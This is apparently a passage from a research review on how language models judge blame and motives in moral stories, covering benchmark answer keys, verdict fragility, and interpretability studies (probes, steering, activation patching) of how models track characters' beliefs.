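Hardly anyone would say that Mia deserves punishment for Tom's mud, but other cases divide people. Suppose two hosts each know that a guest is allergic to nuts but forget to read the ingredients of the cake they serve. The hosts are equally careless, but only one cake contains nuts, so only one guest ends up in hospital. Philosophers call this moral luck, because something outside the hosts' control seems to affect how much blame they deserve. Cushman's results suggest that many people would punish the unlucky host more, but others think the two deserve the same, so whoever writes the answer key has to choose between these views.

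Researchers can also misread such cases if they don't separate carelessness from bad luck. Someone who blames Nora for an accident may be reacting to Omar's illness or may think she should have checked the label. *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin, 2023) reports two experiments on these influences. If a story leaves out how careful Nora was, readers may make different assumptions about it and reach different verdicts even if their moral views are the same.

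People also disagree about how much care is enough. An economic approach, known in American law as the Hand formula, treats someone as negligent if they skip a precaution whose cost B is lower than the probability of harm P times the size of the loss L:

B < P × L.

One formula for negligence compares the effort of a precaution with the loss expected without it. If checking the label would take Nora £1 worth of effort, and not checking carries a 1% chance of £10,000 worth of harm, the expected loss is £100 and she should have checked. Another approach is to judge her by what people normally do. If hosts she knows never read labels, she might not be to blame by this standard, though she would be by the formula. In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), which repeated an earlier study of ordinary people's views, changing what was normal affected models' negligence judgements much more than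 changing the economics did. An answer key based on the formula would mark some of those judgements wrong.

Removing disputed questions can make a benchmark look more neutral than it is. Yu and colleagues had two psychology experts independently judge every question, and the two gave exactly the same rating 86.8% of the time. The researchers kept only the questions on which the experts agreed, discarding about one in eight. This makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes cases where careful readers might reasonably disagree. Models' verdicts are also less stable in some of these cases. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, changes to a story were 2.7 times as likely to reverse a verdict that spread the blame as one that concentrated it.

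Agreement between two experts also doesn't show that people elsewhere would agree. Tong and colleagues caution that reasoning about minds is closely tied to language and cultural norms, and that their benchmark covers only Chinese and English.

Comparisons within a story avoid part of this problem. A test can check whether a model blames Ann more when she knows Ben didn't hear the announcement than when she thinks he did, without fixing the right amount of blame in either case. People may disagree about whether she deserves no blame or a little when she thinks he heard it, but it is much harder to argue that she deserves less blame when she knows he didn't. Yu and colleagues similarly check whether a model ranks the general, the platoon leader and the soldier in the same order as people do, even if it is harsher on all three.

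## Motives, responsibility and the stability of blame

A model's judgements about blame can match people's but depend on different features of the story. Suppose two readers both say that Nora is not to blame for the nut cake, one because the baker misled her and the other because Omar was only slightly ill. If Omar ends up in hospital instead, only the second reader will change the verdict. A test that records only verdicts must include both versions of the story to distinguish the two readers.

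*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, 2026) collected verdicts and reasons from people and models for 500 moral cases. The models often gave the same verdict as most of the people, but even then they weighed considerations such as harm, respect, desert and excuses differently from people. Written reasons don't always reflect how a model reached its verdict, so another approach is to ask for a separate rating of each motive a character might have had.

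### A whistleblower's motives

In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a story about a hospital. Dr Schmitt bills a health insurer for services that patients never received. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper.

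Readers rate 12 statements about what Dr Bauer wanted, on a scale from 1 to 6. Three statements cover each of four motives: duty, helping others, self-interest and harming others. Readers also rate 16 character traits, such as honesty and loyalty. The human ratings come from an earlier study with two samples, of 125 and 742 people. Five models each rated every version of the story 200 times per sample, each time playing a person with a given age, gender and student status.

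Models and people ranked Dr Bauer's character similarly, usually lowest for staying silent and highest for reporting to the hospital or the authorities. For the smaller sample, the correlations between their average ratings were 0.90 or higher. But each correlation is based on only four averages, so it can be high despite a large disagreement. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.92 although it rated a Dr Bauer who stayed silent (4.09) almost the same as one who went to the newspaper (4.08). People rated them 2.70 and 3.38.

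The motives differed much more. This table shows how average ratings changed when Dr Bauer reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet, using the story as the smaller sample read it:

| | Helping others | Harming others | Duty | Self-interest | Character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.01 | +0.66 | +2.55 | −0.80 | +1.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.74 | −0.20 | +1.74 | −1.06 | +1.12 |
| GPT-4o | +2.60 | −0.15 | +3.62 | −0.73 | +2.27 |
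| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.15 | +0.49 | +4.95 | −2.76 | +2.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.65 | +0.26 | +0.62 | −0.31 | +0.62 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +3.52 | −0.38 | +3.93 | −3.07 | +2.61 |

People rated Dr Bauer as no keener to help others when he reported the fraud than when he kept quiet. Every model rated him as keener when he reported it, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. Only 30 people in this sample read the silent version, so the true human change could be anywhere from −0.50 to +0.48, but the larger sample's averages also show little change, about −0.08.

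Some of the disagreement may come from different readings of "others". Silence protects Dr Schmitt, so a reader could see it as an attempt to help a colleague. People rated the silent Dr Bauer's wish to help others at 3.24, while gpt-oss-120b rated it at 1.75.

People were also more suspicious of Dr Bauer's motives when he went to the newspaper. They rated his wish to harm others at 3.68, compared with 1.98 when he told the compliance department. The models' ratings for the newspaper version ranged from 1.32 to 2.63.

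When people did suspect hostility, they thought less of Dr Bauer's character. Each extra point they gave him for wanting to harm others went with a character rating about 0.14 points lower, after controlling for the other motives and the version of the story. The link was significantly weaker in four of the five models. This result is less certain than the averages because the models' ratings bunched near the top of the scale, which can make such links look weaker. Wu and Dreher also used only one story and did not preregister their analysis.

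A model that disagrees with the human ratings isn't necessarily wrong. The story never says why Dr Bauer acted, so people who suspect him of spite have little evidence for it, and a judge who doesn't assume spite may be fairer to him. The models also had little reason to assume that he was so eager to help others. However, a model that misses people's suspicion will mislead anyone who uses it to predict how colleagues will treat a whistleblower, whether or not the suspicion is fair.

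### Inside one model: a linear probe

The model may give Dr Bauer a low hostility rating because it never formed an impression of hostility, or because it formed that impression and left it out of its answer, for example because its training discouraged accusations. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, tried to distinguish these explanations by looking inside Gemma 4 12B, whose internal workings are open to inspection.

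As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers train the weights on labelled texts so that the total is high for texts with some property and low for texts without it. Wu and Shi trained one probe for each motive, using 70 everyday events. They wrote each event in four versions that differed only in the sentence about why the person acted.

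They then applied the probes to the whistleblower story at the point where the model was about to give its rating. To compare a probe's total *s* with the rating, they put both on the same kind of scale. For the probe, this was

internal reading = (s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀),

where s₁ is the average total for texts that state the motive and s₀ is the average for texts that state its opposite. They treated helping others and self-interest as opposites, and likewise duty and harming others. If s₀ is −2, s₁ is 3 and the story scores 0.5, the internal reading is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5. A rating well below the internal reading would be a sign that the model was holding something back.

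| Motive | Told compliance: internal | Told compliance: rating | Told authorities: internal | Told authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Helping others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Harming others | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For self-interest and harming others, the model's ratings and internal readings are both close to zero, so it seems to represent little malice in Dr Bauer. For duty and helping others, the ratings are far above the internal readings, so the model overstates good motives when it answers. It even rates duty higher here than it did for the training texts that stated duty outright.

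The evidence is less complete against suppression than for overstatement. When the story explicitly said that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt, the internal reading was at least 0.90 in every version, but the rating was only 0.52 in one. The model may therefore understate malice that a text states plainly, even if it suppresses little in the original story.

#### What the model writes when nobody lists the motives

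The rating scales listed all four motives for the model, so Wu and Shi also looked at which ones it would mention on its own. They used a similar story about Stephan, who works for an insurance company and learns that colleagues have misled customers. In the original human study, 201 people wrote why they thought he acted as he did. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version.

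Depending on the version, 8.5% to 16.3% of people mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. Gemma did so in 0% to 1% of its answers. When the researchers added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge, Gemma's share rose to between 55% and 93%. With a sentence of similar length about moving an armchair, it was 7% or less, so the rise came from the grudge and not merely from the extra text. Gemma can attribute malice, but it seems to do so only when the story gives a reason for it.

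The answers also support the idea that people see silence as a way of helping. When Stephan kept quiet, 53% of people and 13% of Gemma's answers mentioned concern for others.

#### Changing the activations

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. To test whether these signals affect the ratings, Wu and Shi changed the activations *h* directly, a technique called steering:

h′ = h + α(μ₁ − μ₀).

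Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations for texts that state a motive and texts that state its opposite, so α = 1 adds the whole difference between the two averages. The researchers reversed the direction to weaken a motive.

Steering towards hostility raised the hostility rating smoothly, and it matched the human average at α = 0.88. The rating for helping others fell to the human level at α = 0.27. The duty rating hardly changed until α = 0.8, then fell so steeply that at α = 1 it was 0.80 points below the human average.

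No single push reproduced the human pattern. The push towards hostility also raised the self-interest rating almost to the human level and increased the rating for helping others, which was already too high. The activations clearly influence the ratings, but this method doesn't change the rating of one motive at a time.

#### Newer models and the limits of the probe

In October 2026, Wu and Shi gave the whistleblower story to Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, all four models rated him higher than people did on eagerness to help others (by 0.59 to 1.59 points), and lower on self-interest (by 0.10 to 1.46) and hostility (by 0.08 to 1.71). The charitable view of whistleblowers therefore persists in recent models. The researchers couldn't inspect these models' activations, so the cause may differ from that in Gemma.

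Even in Gemma, a low reading doesn't prove that a motive is absent, because a linear probe detects only what a weighted sum can pick up. In one check, Wu and Shi added a sentence saying that Dr Bauer and Dr Schmitt were rivals for a position. The rescaled rating for self-interest rose by 0.50 but the internal reading rose by only 0.03, so the rating must have drawn on something that the probe largely missed.

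### Reading intention into a bad side effect

Models seem to infer good motives from Dr Bauer's good deed. Similarly, in the Knobe effect, people infer that a side effect was intended because it was harmful. Joshua Knobe's original story is about a company chairman whose decision has either a harmful or a helpful side effect.

*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 gave nearly uniform answers to that story. It assigned the chairman "a lot of blame" for the harmful side effect in every run and "a lot of praise" for the helpful one in 516 of 520 runs. People's answers usually vary much more, so the average answer of such a model is of little use for estimating the range of human opinion.

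Raimondi and colleagues, whose scenarios include Bill and his gadget, measured the size of the effect by subtracting the average intention rating (out of 10) for good side effects from the average for bad ones:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

The gap for people was 3.15, so the largest model showed almost twice the human bias. The human figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from 22 people who read 20 of the 80 scenarios. The change within each model is stronger evidence, and it suggests that fine-tuning is the main source of the bias.

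The researchers also removed the bias from the three smaller models in the table. A model processes text in a series of layers. When they replaced each fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with those from the same model before fine-tuning, the gap fell to 0.03 or less. They conclude that the bias is located in a small set of layers. However, the replacement also discards everything the fine-tuned model computed in earlier layers, so the result doesn't show that any one layer produces the bias.

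### Who is to blame when a team fails

Bill acts alone, but people often have to divide blame between partners. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, in *Actual or counterfactual?*, a 2025 paper, used a task in which two contestants try to lift a box. Each has a strength and puts in a percentage of effort, and force is strength times effort. They succeed if their combined force is at least the weight of the box. Suppose the box weighs 9:

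| | Strength | Effort | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| Ben | 10 | 40% | 4 |

They fail by one unit. Ann and Ben are equally to blame if blame depends on force, but Ben deserves more if it depends on effort, because Ann gave everything she had. Blame can also depend on what each could have done. The researchers calculate the chance that a randomly chosen higher level of effort would have changed the result. Ann can't try any harder, so her chance is zero. Ben needed at least 50% effort, and 51 of the 60 whole percentages above his 40% are enough, so his chance is 85%.

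An earlier study had found that people's judgements fit best with an average of two things: how hard each person tried, and how much difference extra effort by either partner could have made. Xiang and colleagues compared this effort account with six simpler ones for ten models. The table gives the correlations for four of the larger models, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| | Failure: force | Failure: effort account | Success: force | Success: effort account |
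|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

When the lift failed, most of the larger models assigned blame mainly according to how much force the person had used. In a case like Ann's, they would tend to blame a weak person who tried as hard as possible as much as a strong person who held back and used the same force. Judging this way ignores the excuse that the person couldn't have done more, which people take seriously.

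The researchers suggest that models may be worse at imagining how a failure could have been avoided than how a success could have been lost. But the two accounts fit the successes almost equally well, so those cases are weak evidence of which one a model follows. Models may rely on force for both successes and failures.

Some small models tended to blame failures on the contestant who contributed *more*. Qwen 2.5 7B's blame for failures, for example, had a correlation of −0.78 with the force account. It may have been assigning credit instead of blame.

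All ten models date from 2024 or earlier and gave a number without reasoning first. The prompt also stated each contestant's force, which made force easy to rely on. *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) found the same reliance on force when three models assigned rewards as well as responsibility.

### Which changes to a story should change the verdict

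A good judge would blame Nora more if we added to the story that the baker had warned her about the nuts, but would give the same verdict if we added only that it was raining. Stability alone doesn't show good judgement, because a model that blames Nora equally whatever the details is also stable.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, by Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva, tested both kinds of change. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One model rewrote each post in 11 ways. Four others, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then assigned fault to the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, with the option of giving no verdict. A verdict "flipped" if it differed from the model's most common answer in three runs on the original post.

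These are some of the changes:

| Change | Does it add moral evidence? | Verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| A remark about the weather or a similar detail | no | 8.1% |
| First person, without the forum's usual language | no | 21.3% |
| Third person, with "I" replaced by "the main person" | no | 27.3% |
| The narrator admits to having reacted this way before | yes | 12.1% |
| The other person has a history of such behaviour | yes | 10.6% |
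| Friends say the narrator was wrong | a little | 11.6% |
| The narrator denies having done anything wrong | hardly any | 11.0% |

Changing the point of view flipped a quarter of the verdicts, about twice as many as adding evidence did. Ideally, evidence would have the larger effect. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the new evidence was a single sentence and often supported the verdict the model had already given. But it is hard to justify changing so many verdicts because of how someone tells a story.

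Some of those flips may not be mistakes. In one post, a narrator asks about a gaming chair that "my ex" gave them, and the third-person version calls the ex "their partner". That difference might affect who a reader thinks should have the chair. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their retellings can subtly change how close people seem or what they appear to intend.

Small, irrelevant details had less effect. The authors treat the verdict changes that followed them as noise, because the models gave inconsistent answers to about 8% of the unchanged posts over three runs. But that figure overstates how often a single answer varies. In most of those inconsistent posts, two of the three answers would have agreed, so across all the unchanged posts a single new answer would differ from the usual one perhaps 3% to 6% of the time. Irrelevant details therefore probably change a few verdicts.

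#### Verdicts that change most easily

Stability also depended heavily on the original verdict:

| Original verdict | Flipped |
|---|---|
| Other person at fault | 8.9% |
| Narrator at fault | 29.8% |
| Everyone at fault | 50.6% |
| No one at fault | 54.0% |

The order of these rates is more trustworthy than their exact values. "Other person at fault" made up 55.6% of the original verdicts, so at these rates at least 18% of all verdicts would have flipped, but the paper reports 12.4% overall. It also gives a rate of 30.2% for "no one at fault" in another passage.

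Verdicts are probably least stable in the most debatable cases. In a separate set of 1,618 real dilemmas, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) found that models matched human judgements well only where people largely agreed with one another.

One unstable verdict concerns a man whose girlfriend gets anxious after drinking caffeine. When she asks for a cup of Earl Grey, he questions whether she really wants it. Three of the four models gave the verdict that no one was at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question, whether he was wrong to ask her, with the statement "I don't think I did anything wrong here," and three models found him at fault. His confidence may make him seem less considerate, but it doesn't change what he did to her.

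#### Changing the question instead of the story

Verdicts also changed when the story stayed the same. When the models had to explain themselves before giving a verdict instead of afterwards, 22.8% of verdicts flipped. Moving the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that sets out how a model should behave, flipped 22.5%. Four older reasoning models also flipped 19.4% of their verdicts on the larger set of stories used for these tests.

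The paper concludes that the way of asking matters more than any change to the story. However, these tests used equal numbers of stories from the four verdict groups, so fragile verdicts made up a much larger share than in the main set. That alone would raise the tests' flip rates.

When the models received a story with no instructions, 55% of verdicts differed from the original ones. The share blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, because the models tended to offer sympathy and practical advice instead. Another model inferred a verdict from each reply. Two people who tried the same task agreed on only 66% of the replies, so some of the apparent changes are probably classification errors.

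#### Distractions with no bearing on the case

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested irrelevant changes more cleanly by leaving each moral case as it was and putting a short, unrelated anecdote before it, such as one about a foul smell or a pleasant picnic. For everyday actions, unpleasant anecdotes raised Gemma 3 4B's probability of answering "It's wrong" by 48 percentage points. On Reddit posts like those in the previous study, the anecdotes also shifted verdicts, but in no consistent direction.

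An unrelated text before a question can change a model's answer even when the text's mood is neutral. In cases with a clearly right choice, Llama 3.2 3B was about 30 points less likely to make that choice after an unpleasant anecdote than with no anecdote, but at most 9 points less likely than after a neutral one. So at least about 21 points of the drop came from having an unrelated text before the question.

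## How models compute beliefs internally

Two models can give the same answers about a story by different methods, so answers alone may not show which method a model used. With open-weight models, researchers can study the method directly, as Wu and Shi did with probes for motives and You and colleagues did by blocking attention to parts of HOPTOM stories. Much of the work on beliefs relies on another technique, swapping activations between two nearly identical stories.

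### Attention heads and activation patching

A model represents each token with numbers called activations, which it updates in every layer. In the first layer, the activations for "beer" encode little more than the word itself. In later layers, they can also encode information from the rest of the story, such as who poured the beer.

Components called attention heads bring that information in by copying it from earlier tokens to later ones. Qwen2.5-14B, a model that comes up several times below, has 48 layers with 40 heads each. A head compares the current token with each earlier one, gives each pair a matching score and turns the scores into weights:

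weight of token *s* = exp(score of *s*) / sum of exp(score) over all the tokens.

If there are only two tokens, scores of 3 and 1 give them weights of 88% and 12%, so the head copies mostly from the first. Training determines what counts as a match and what the head copies from it.

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two matched stories and save the activations from one. They then run it on the other story again, replacing some of its activations with the saved ones. If the answer changes, the replaced activations must have affected it, which a probe alone can't show.

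In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) give a model a story in which David fills a bottle with beer. Asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model answers "unknown" because Bob is not in the story. In the matched story, Bob fills the bottle. Copying Bob's activations from that story into the first one changes the answer to "beer".

This shows where the relevant information is but not what it consists of. To find that out, researchers choose pairs of stories for which competing explanations predict different answers.

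### The lookback mechanism

Prakash and colleagues wrote a set of simple stories, called CausalToM, in which only the names, containers and contents vary. In one, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to output what one of them believes a container holds, or "unknown" if that person has no belief about it.

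The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which answered 95% of these questions correctly. It scored 92% when the story also said who could see whom. Most of the smaller models did much worse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 72% without that information and 31% with it.

The researchers found that the model works rather like a cloakroom, where an attendant pins a number to a coat and gives its owner a ticket with the same number. The model puts one copy of a label next to a piece of information and another copy at a later token. When an attention head matches the two copies, it brings the information forward. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. To answer what Carla believes the cup contains, the model uses two:

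1. It labels Bob, the bottle and beer as the first character, object and drink, and Carla, the cup and coffee as the second.
2. It stores copies of the labels for Carla and the cup in the activations for "coffee", which ties the three together.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their labels to the final token of the prompt. They match the ones stored at "coffee", and the model retrieves the label "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
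4. It matches "second drink" to the same label at "coffee" and retrieves the word itself. This is the answer lookback.

The best evidence for step 4 comes from the answer "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The matched story reverses the order and changes the drinks, so Carla fills her cup with tea before Bob fills his bottle. The right answers are "coffee" in the original and "tea" in the matched story. If the final token already holds the answer, patching it into the original story should produce "tea". If the token holds only the label "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer".

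Patching any layer between 34 and 52 consistently produced "beer", while patching after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 pairs. The model therefore works out which drink it needs before it retrieves the word. The "beer" result would be hard to explain if the model simply carried the answer forward from the start.

#### When one character can see another

Some versions of the story add that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she can't observe his, so Bob should now know that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model attaches a label to the sentence about who can see whom, and later uses a copy of that label to retrieve information about Carla when answering a question about Bob.

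They tested this with pairs of stories in which a character either could or couldn't see the other. The table shows when patching changed "unknown" to the drink that the character would have seen:

| Tokens patched | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The sentences about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer prompt | after 31 |
| Both | from 10 onward |

Between layers 24 and 31, the two changes worked only when made together. A lookback would produce this pattern because it relies on two matching markers, and changing only one breaks the match. The researchers think the model probably retrieves Carla's label, but they can't confirm this using stories with only two characters.

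#### How far the evidence goes

The causal evidence is strong for these stories. The same patching experiments gave similar results in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. Llama-3-70B also appears to use lookbacks on BigToM, the benchmark with the oat milk story, although it stores the information in different parts of its activations there. Prakash and colleagues call that evidence preliminary because BigToM's stories don't allow all of the same tests.

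CausalToM leaves out much of what makes reasoning about beliefs difficult, though. The prompt tells the model that characters form beliefs only about what they do or observe. Nobody refills a container, so no character has a false belief about what is inside. Each either knows the contents or has no belief about them. The experiments therefore mostly explain how a model looks up who knows what when the text spells it out. With three characters, none of the three models reliably answered questions that depended on who could see whom.

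### Detecting that a belief is out of date

In a false-belief story, the model also has to choose between where an object was and where it is now. Sahin and colleagues studied this choice in Qwen2.5-14B, and in less detail in Gemma-2-27B. They compared beliefs with two things that can go out of date without involving a mind:

| | Out of date | Up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice drives off before Bob moves his food truck from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane | Alice watches him move it |
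| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture of the truck before the move | The photographer takes it after the move |
| Python code | `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of list a, which stays the same when a changes | `b = a` gives the same list a second name, so b changes with a |

The researchers patched one attention head at a time at the final token. To distinguish heads that carry whether a belief is out of date from heads that carry only the answer, they paired stories with the same answer, Elm Avenue. In the first, Alice misses the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane. In the second, she watches it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue. Patching a head from the second story into the first should make no difference if the head carries only the answer. If it carries whether the belief is out of date, the patch should push the first story's answer towards Juniper Lane, as if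 Alice had seen the move.

Heads that did this were concentrated in layers 29 to 35 of Qwen. Another group, in layers 36 to 46, mattered when the answer changed but the belief's status did not. Sahin and colleagues call the first function divergence detection and the second answer retrieval. When a pair of stories differed in both ways, the sum of each head's two separate effects closely predicted its combined effect, with a correlation of 0.98 across all 1,920 heads.

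#### Photographs and Python

The heads that detected outdated beliefs were largely the same ones that detected outdated photographs and copied lists. Across all heads, the correlation was 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and 0.87 between beliefs and code.

The signals could also replace one another. The researchers measured how the divergence heads' activations changed when a photograph was out of date, then added that difference while the model read belief stories. This pushed the model towards the other answer slightly more than adding the difference measured on belief stories did. The difference measured on code had about three quarters of the effect of the belief-story difference.

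Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The belief signal had 68% of the photograph signal's effect on photograph stories and only 36% of the code signal's effect on code. The three tasks therefore share much, but not all, of their internal computation.

The stories always mention the outdated location first, so a head that used the shortcut of naming the first location would look just like a divergence head. To test this, the researchers wrote Python programs in which the position of the answer could vary separately. When they kept that position the same in both programs, patching still had about 90% or more of its usual effect. This makes the shortcut an unlikely explanation for the code results, but nobody has run the same check on the belief stories.

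How the two groups of heads work together is also only partly settled. Changing the divergence signal made the retrieval heads attend more to the other location, but the model switched its answer to that location in only 31% of true-belief stories and 5% of false-belief ones. The signal therefore influences which location the model retrieves but doesn't control it alone.

#### Is there anything special about beliefs?

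In people, the right temporoparietal junction responds much more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about false photographs. Many researchers take this as evidence that people have machinery specialised for thinking about minds. Sahin and colleagues found no counterpart in Qwen, so the model's success on the Sally-Anne pattern does not support the claim that it has a specialised ability.

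The result doesn't rule out machinery specific to minds either, because such machinery could operate before the final token, the only one the researchers patched. By then the model may already have inferred that Alice missed the move. Beliefs and photographs differ most at that earlier step, because the model has to account for what Alice could see in one case and when the photographer took the picture in the other.

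Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, reached a similar result with a different method. They used short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, they found that one part of the activations holds a colour, whether it is the believed colour or the real one. Another part, at the end of the question, selects which of the two the model reports.

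To test the selecting part, the researchers copied its activations from a text about a belief that involved a different object and colour, such as a green hat, and inserted them where the model was about to give the cup's real colour. The model switched to "blue", the colour Anna believed the cup to be, every time and never to "green". The inserted activations made the model report a belief but did not determine which colour it gave. When the researchers removed this part from OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 96% to zero.

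The selecting part also handles contexts other than beliefs. A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), trained a way of controlling one kind of context, such as "if things were different", and applied it to others, such as beliefs, paintings and the past. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random change and 1 is full control, this method averaged 0.71 to 0.89 in three models with about 3 billion parameters. These models seem to handle "Anna believes the cup is blue" much as they handle "yesterday the cup was blue".

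### Shared components for theory of mind and pragmatic language

If a model reuses mechanisms across tasks, it may use some of the same ones for theory of mind and for pragmatic language, which involves understanding what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. For example, a listener has to consider what the speaker believes to notice that "lovely weather" is ironic when said in a storm. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, call the idea of shared mechanisms "functional integration", as opposed to "specialisation".

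One study first compared the scores of 48 open models on 22 theory of mind datasets and 16 pragmatic ones. Models that did better on one kind tended to do better on the other, with a correlation of 0.68. Stronger models do better on most tests, so this correlation alone is weak evidence of a specific link between the two skills. But a model's theory of mind score predicted its pragmatic score better than its scores on two general language tests did.

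The researchers looked for shared components using functional localisation, a method from brain imaging. In a typical pair of texts, Mia moves Tom's keys in one while he is out running, and in the other a printed bus schedule goes out of date when the bus company changes a route. Both involve outdated information, but only the first involves a belief. GPT-5 wrote most of the texts, which were modelled on stories from brain-imaging studies. The texts also covered communication, economic games and moral responsibility.

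For each number in a model's activations, called a unit, the team tested whether it differed reliably between texts with mental states and control texts. They selected at most the top 1% of units and set them to zero in 20 models. For comparison, they also zeroed the same number of units that had shown the least difference. The table gives the results across all models and all sets of stories, with 95% intervals. Larger numbers mean a bigger effect, on the scale of the statistical model:

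| Prediction | Estimate | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind scores fall | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | yes |
| They fall more than with the comparison units | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | yes |
| Pragmatic scores fall | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | yes |
| They fall more than with the comparison units | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | yes |
| General language scores do not fall | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35) | no clear fall |
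| Pragmatic scores fall more than general language scores | 0.17 (−0.07 to 0.41) | no |

Tsvilodub and colleagues call this "suggestive evidence" for functional integration, which seems right. By their estimates, zeroing the comparison units caused about three quarters as much damage, so most of the drop came from zeroing units at all, regardless of which ones. The interval for general language also includes a drop as large as the one for theory of mind.

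Only the units found with stories about beliefs and economic games caused clearly more damage when zeroed than the comparison units did. The units found with stories about communication did not, although they should be the most relevant to pragmatic language. Zeroing the selected units also hurt entity tracking, the ability to follow what is where as a text changes, by a similar amount, so some of the shared mechanisms may have little to do with reasoning about minds.

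This is compatible with the result on photographs. The method used outdated schedules and photographs as controls, so it tends to leave out any unit that responds equally to an outdated belief and an outdated schedule. Sahin and colleagues instead looked for what beliefs have in common with other things. A model could have components specific to mental states as well as the shared ones they looked for.

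### Does general-purpose machinery count against theory of mind?

These findings could mean that the models don't have theory of mind, at least when they answer questions about simple false-belief stories. A model can pass the Sally-Anne test, which was meant to require reasoning about a mind, by checking whether a stored piece of information is out of date. It can do the same for a Python list, so on this reading it treats a character's name, such as "Alice", much like the name of a variable.

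On the opposing view, a system has an ability if it can do the task, even if none of its parts are reserved for that task. A computer can do payroll even though it uses the same processor to draw pictures. People also need general abilities, such as memory, to follow what a character in a story believes. By the same reasoning, a model attributes a belief to a character if it works out what she saw, infers what she believes and predicts what she will do, even if it uses the same attention heads to read code.

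The second reading is better in principle. Theory of mind, as researchers usually define it, doesn't require dedicated machinery, so showing that a component is general doesn't show that the ability is missing. But the studies so far support this reading only in part. They explain how a model retrieves the right entry once it has determined what a character knows, but there is much less evidence on how it determines that.

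In CausalToM, the text states who can see whom. Steele and colleagues likewise told the model which of two people an observer saw painting a cup. Swapping the person the observer saw changed the answer about 99% of the time, but they didn't locate the part of the model responsible. GPT-4's trouble with transparent containers arose when it had to infer what a character would recognise by looking. A model with a perfect lookup mechanism could still make that mistake.

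A model must also use the beliefs it represents. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) changed models' internal representations of an opponent's strategy in repeated games. The models' own play moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, and the paper concludes that these representations influence a model's choices only weakly. This weak influence resembles the gap between explicit and applied questions in SimpleToM.

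How models compute nested beliefs is mostly untested. The experiments by Prakash and colleagues and by Sahin and colleagues cover only first-order beliefs. Steele and colleagues report, from preliminary tests on single models, that a second-order belief uses the same store for the colour as a first-order belief but a separate part for selecting. It is unknown whether this would extend to a third or fourth character.

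The models are also old or small compared with the strongest models of late 2026. Llama-3.1-405B, the largest, dates from 2024, and most of the others have between 3 and 70 billion parameters. Researchers outside the companies usually can't patch the activations of closed frontier models, so they don't know whether those models use lookbacks or the same kind of divergence heads.

Current models also often write out their reasoning before they answer, whereas these experiments mostly examined the computation just before a one-word answer. A model that has already written "Alice didn't see the truck move" can use that sentence instead of working out her belief at the final token. Patching the final token would then show how the model uses the sentence, and researchers would have to patch earlier tokens to find out how it concluded that Alice didn't see the move.

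## What test scores show about capability

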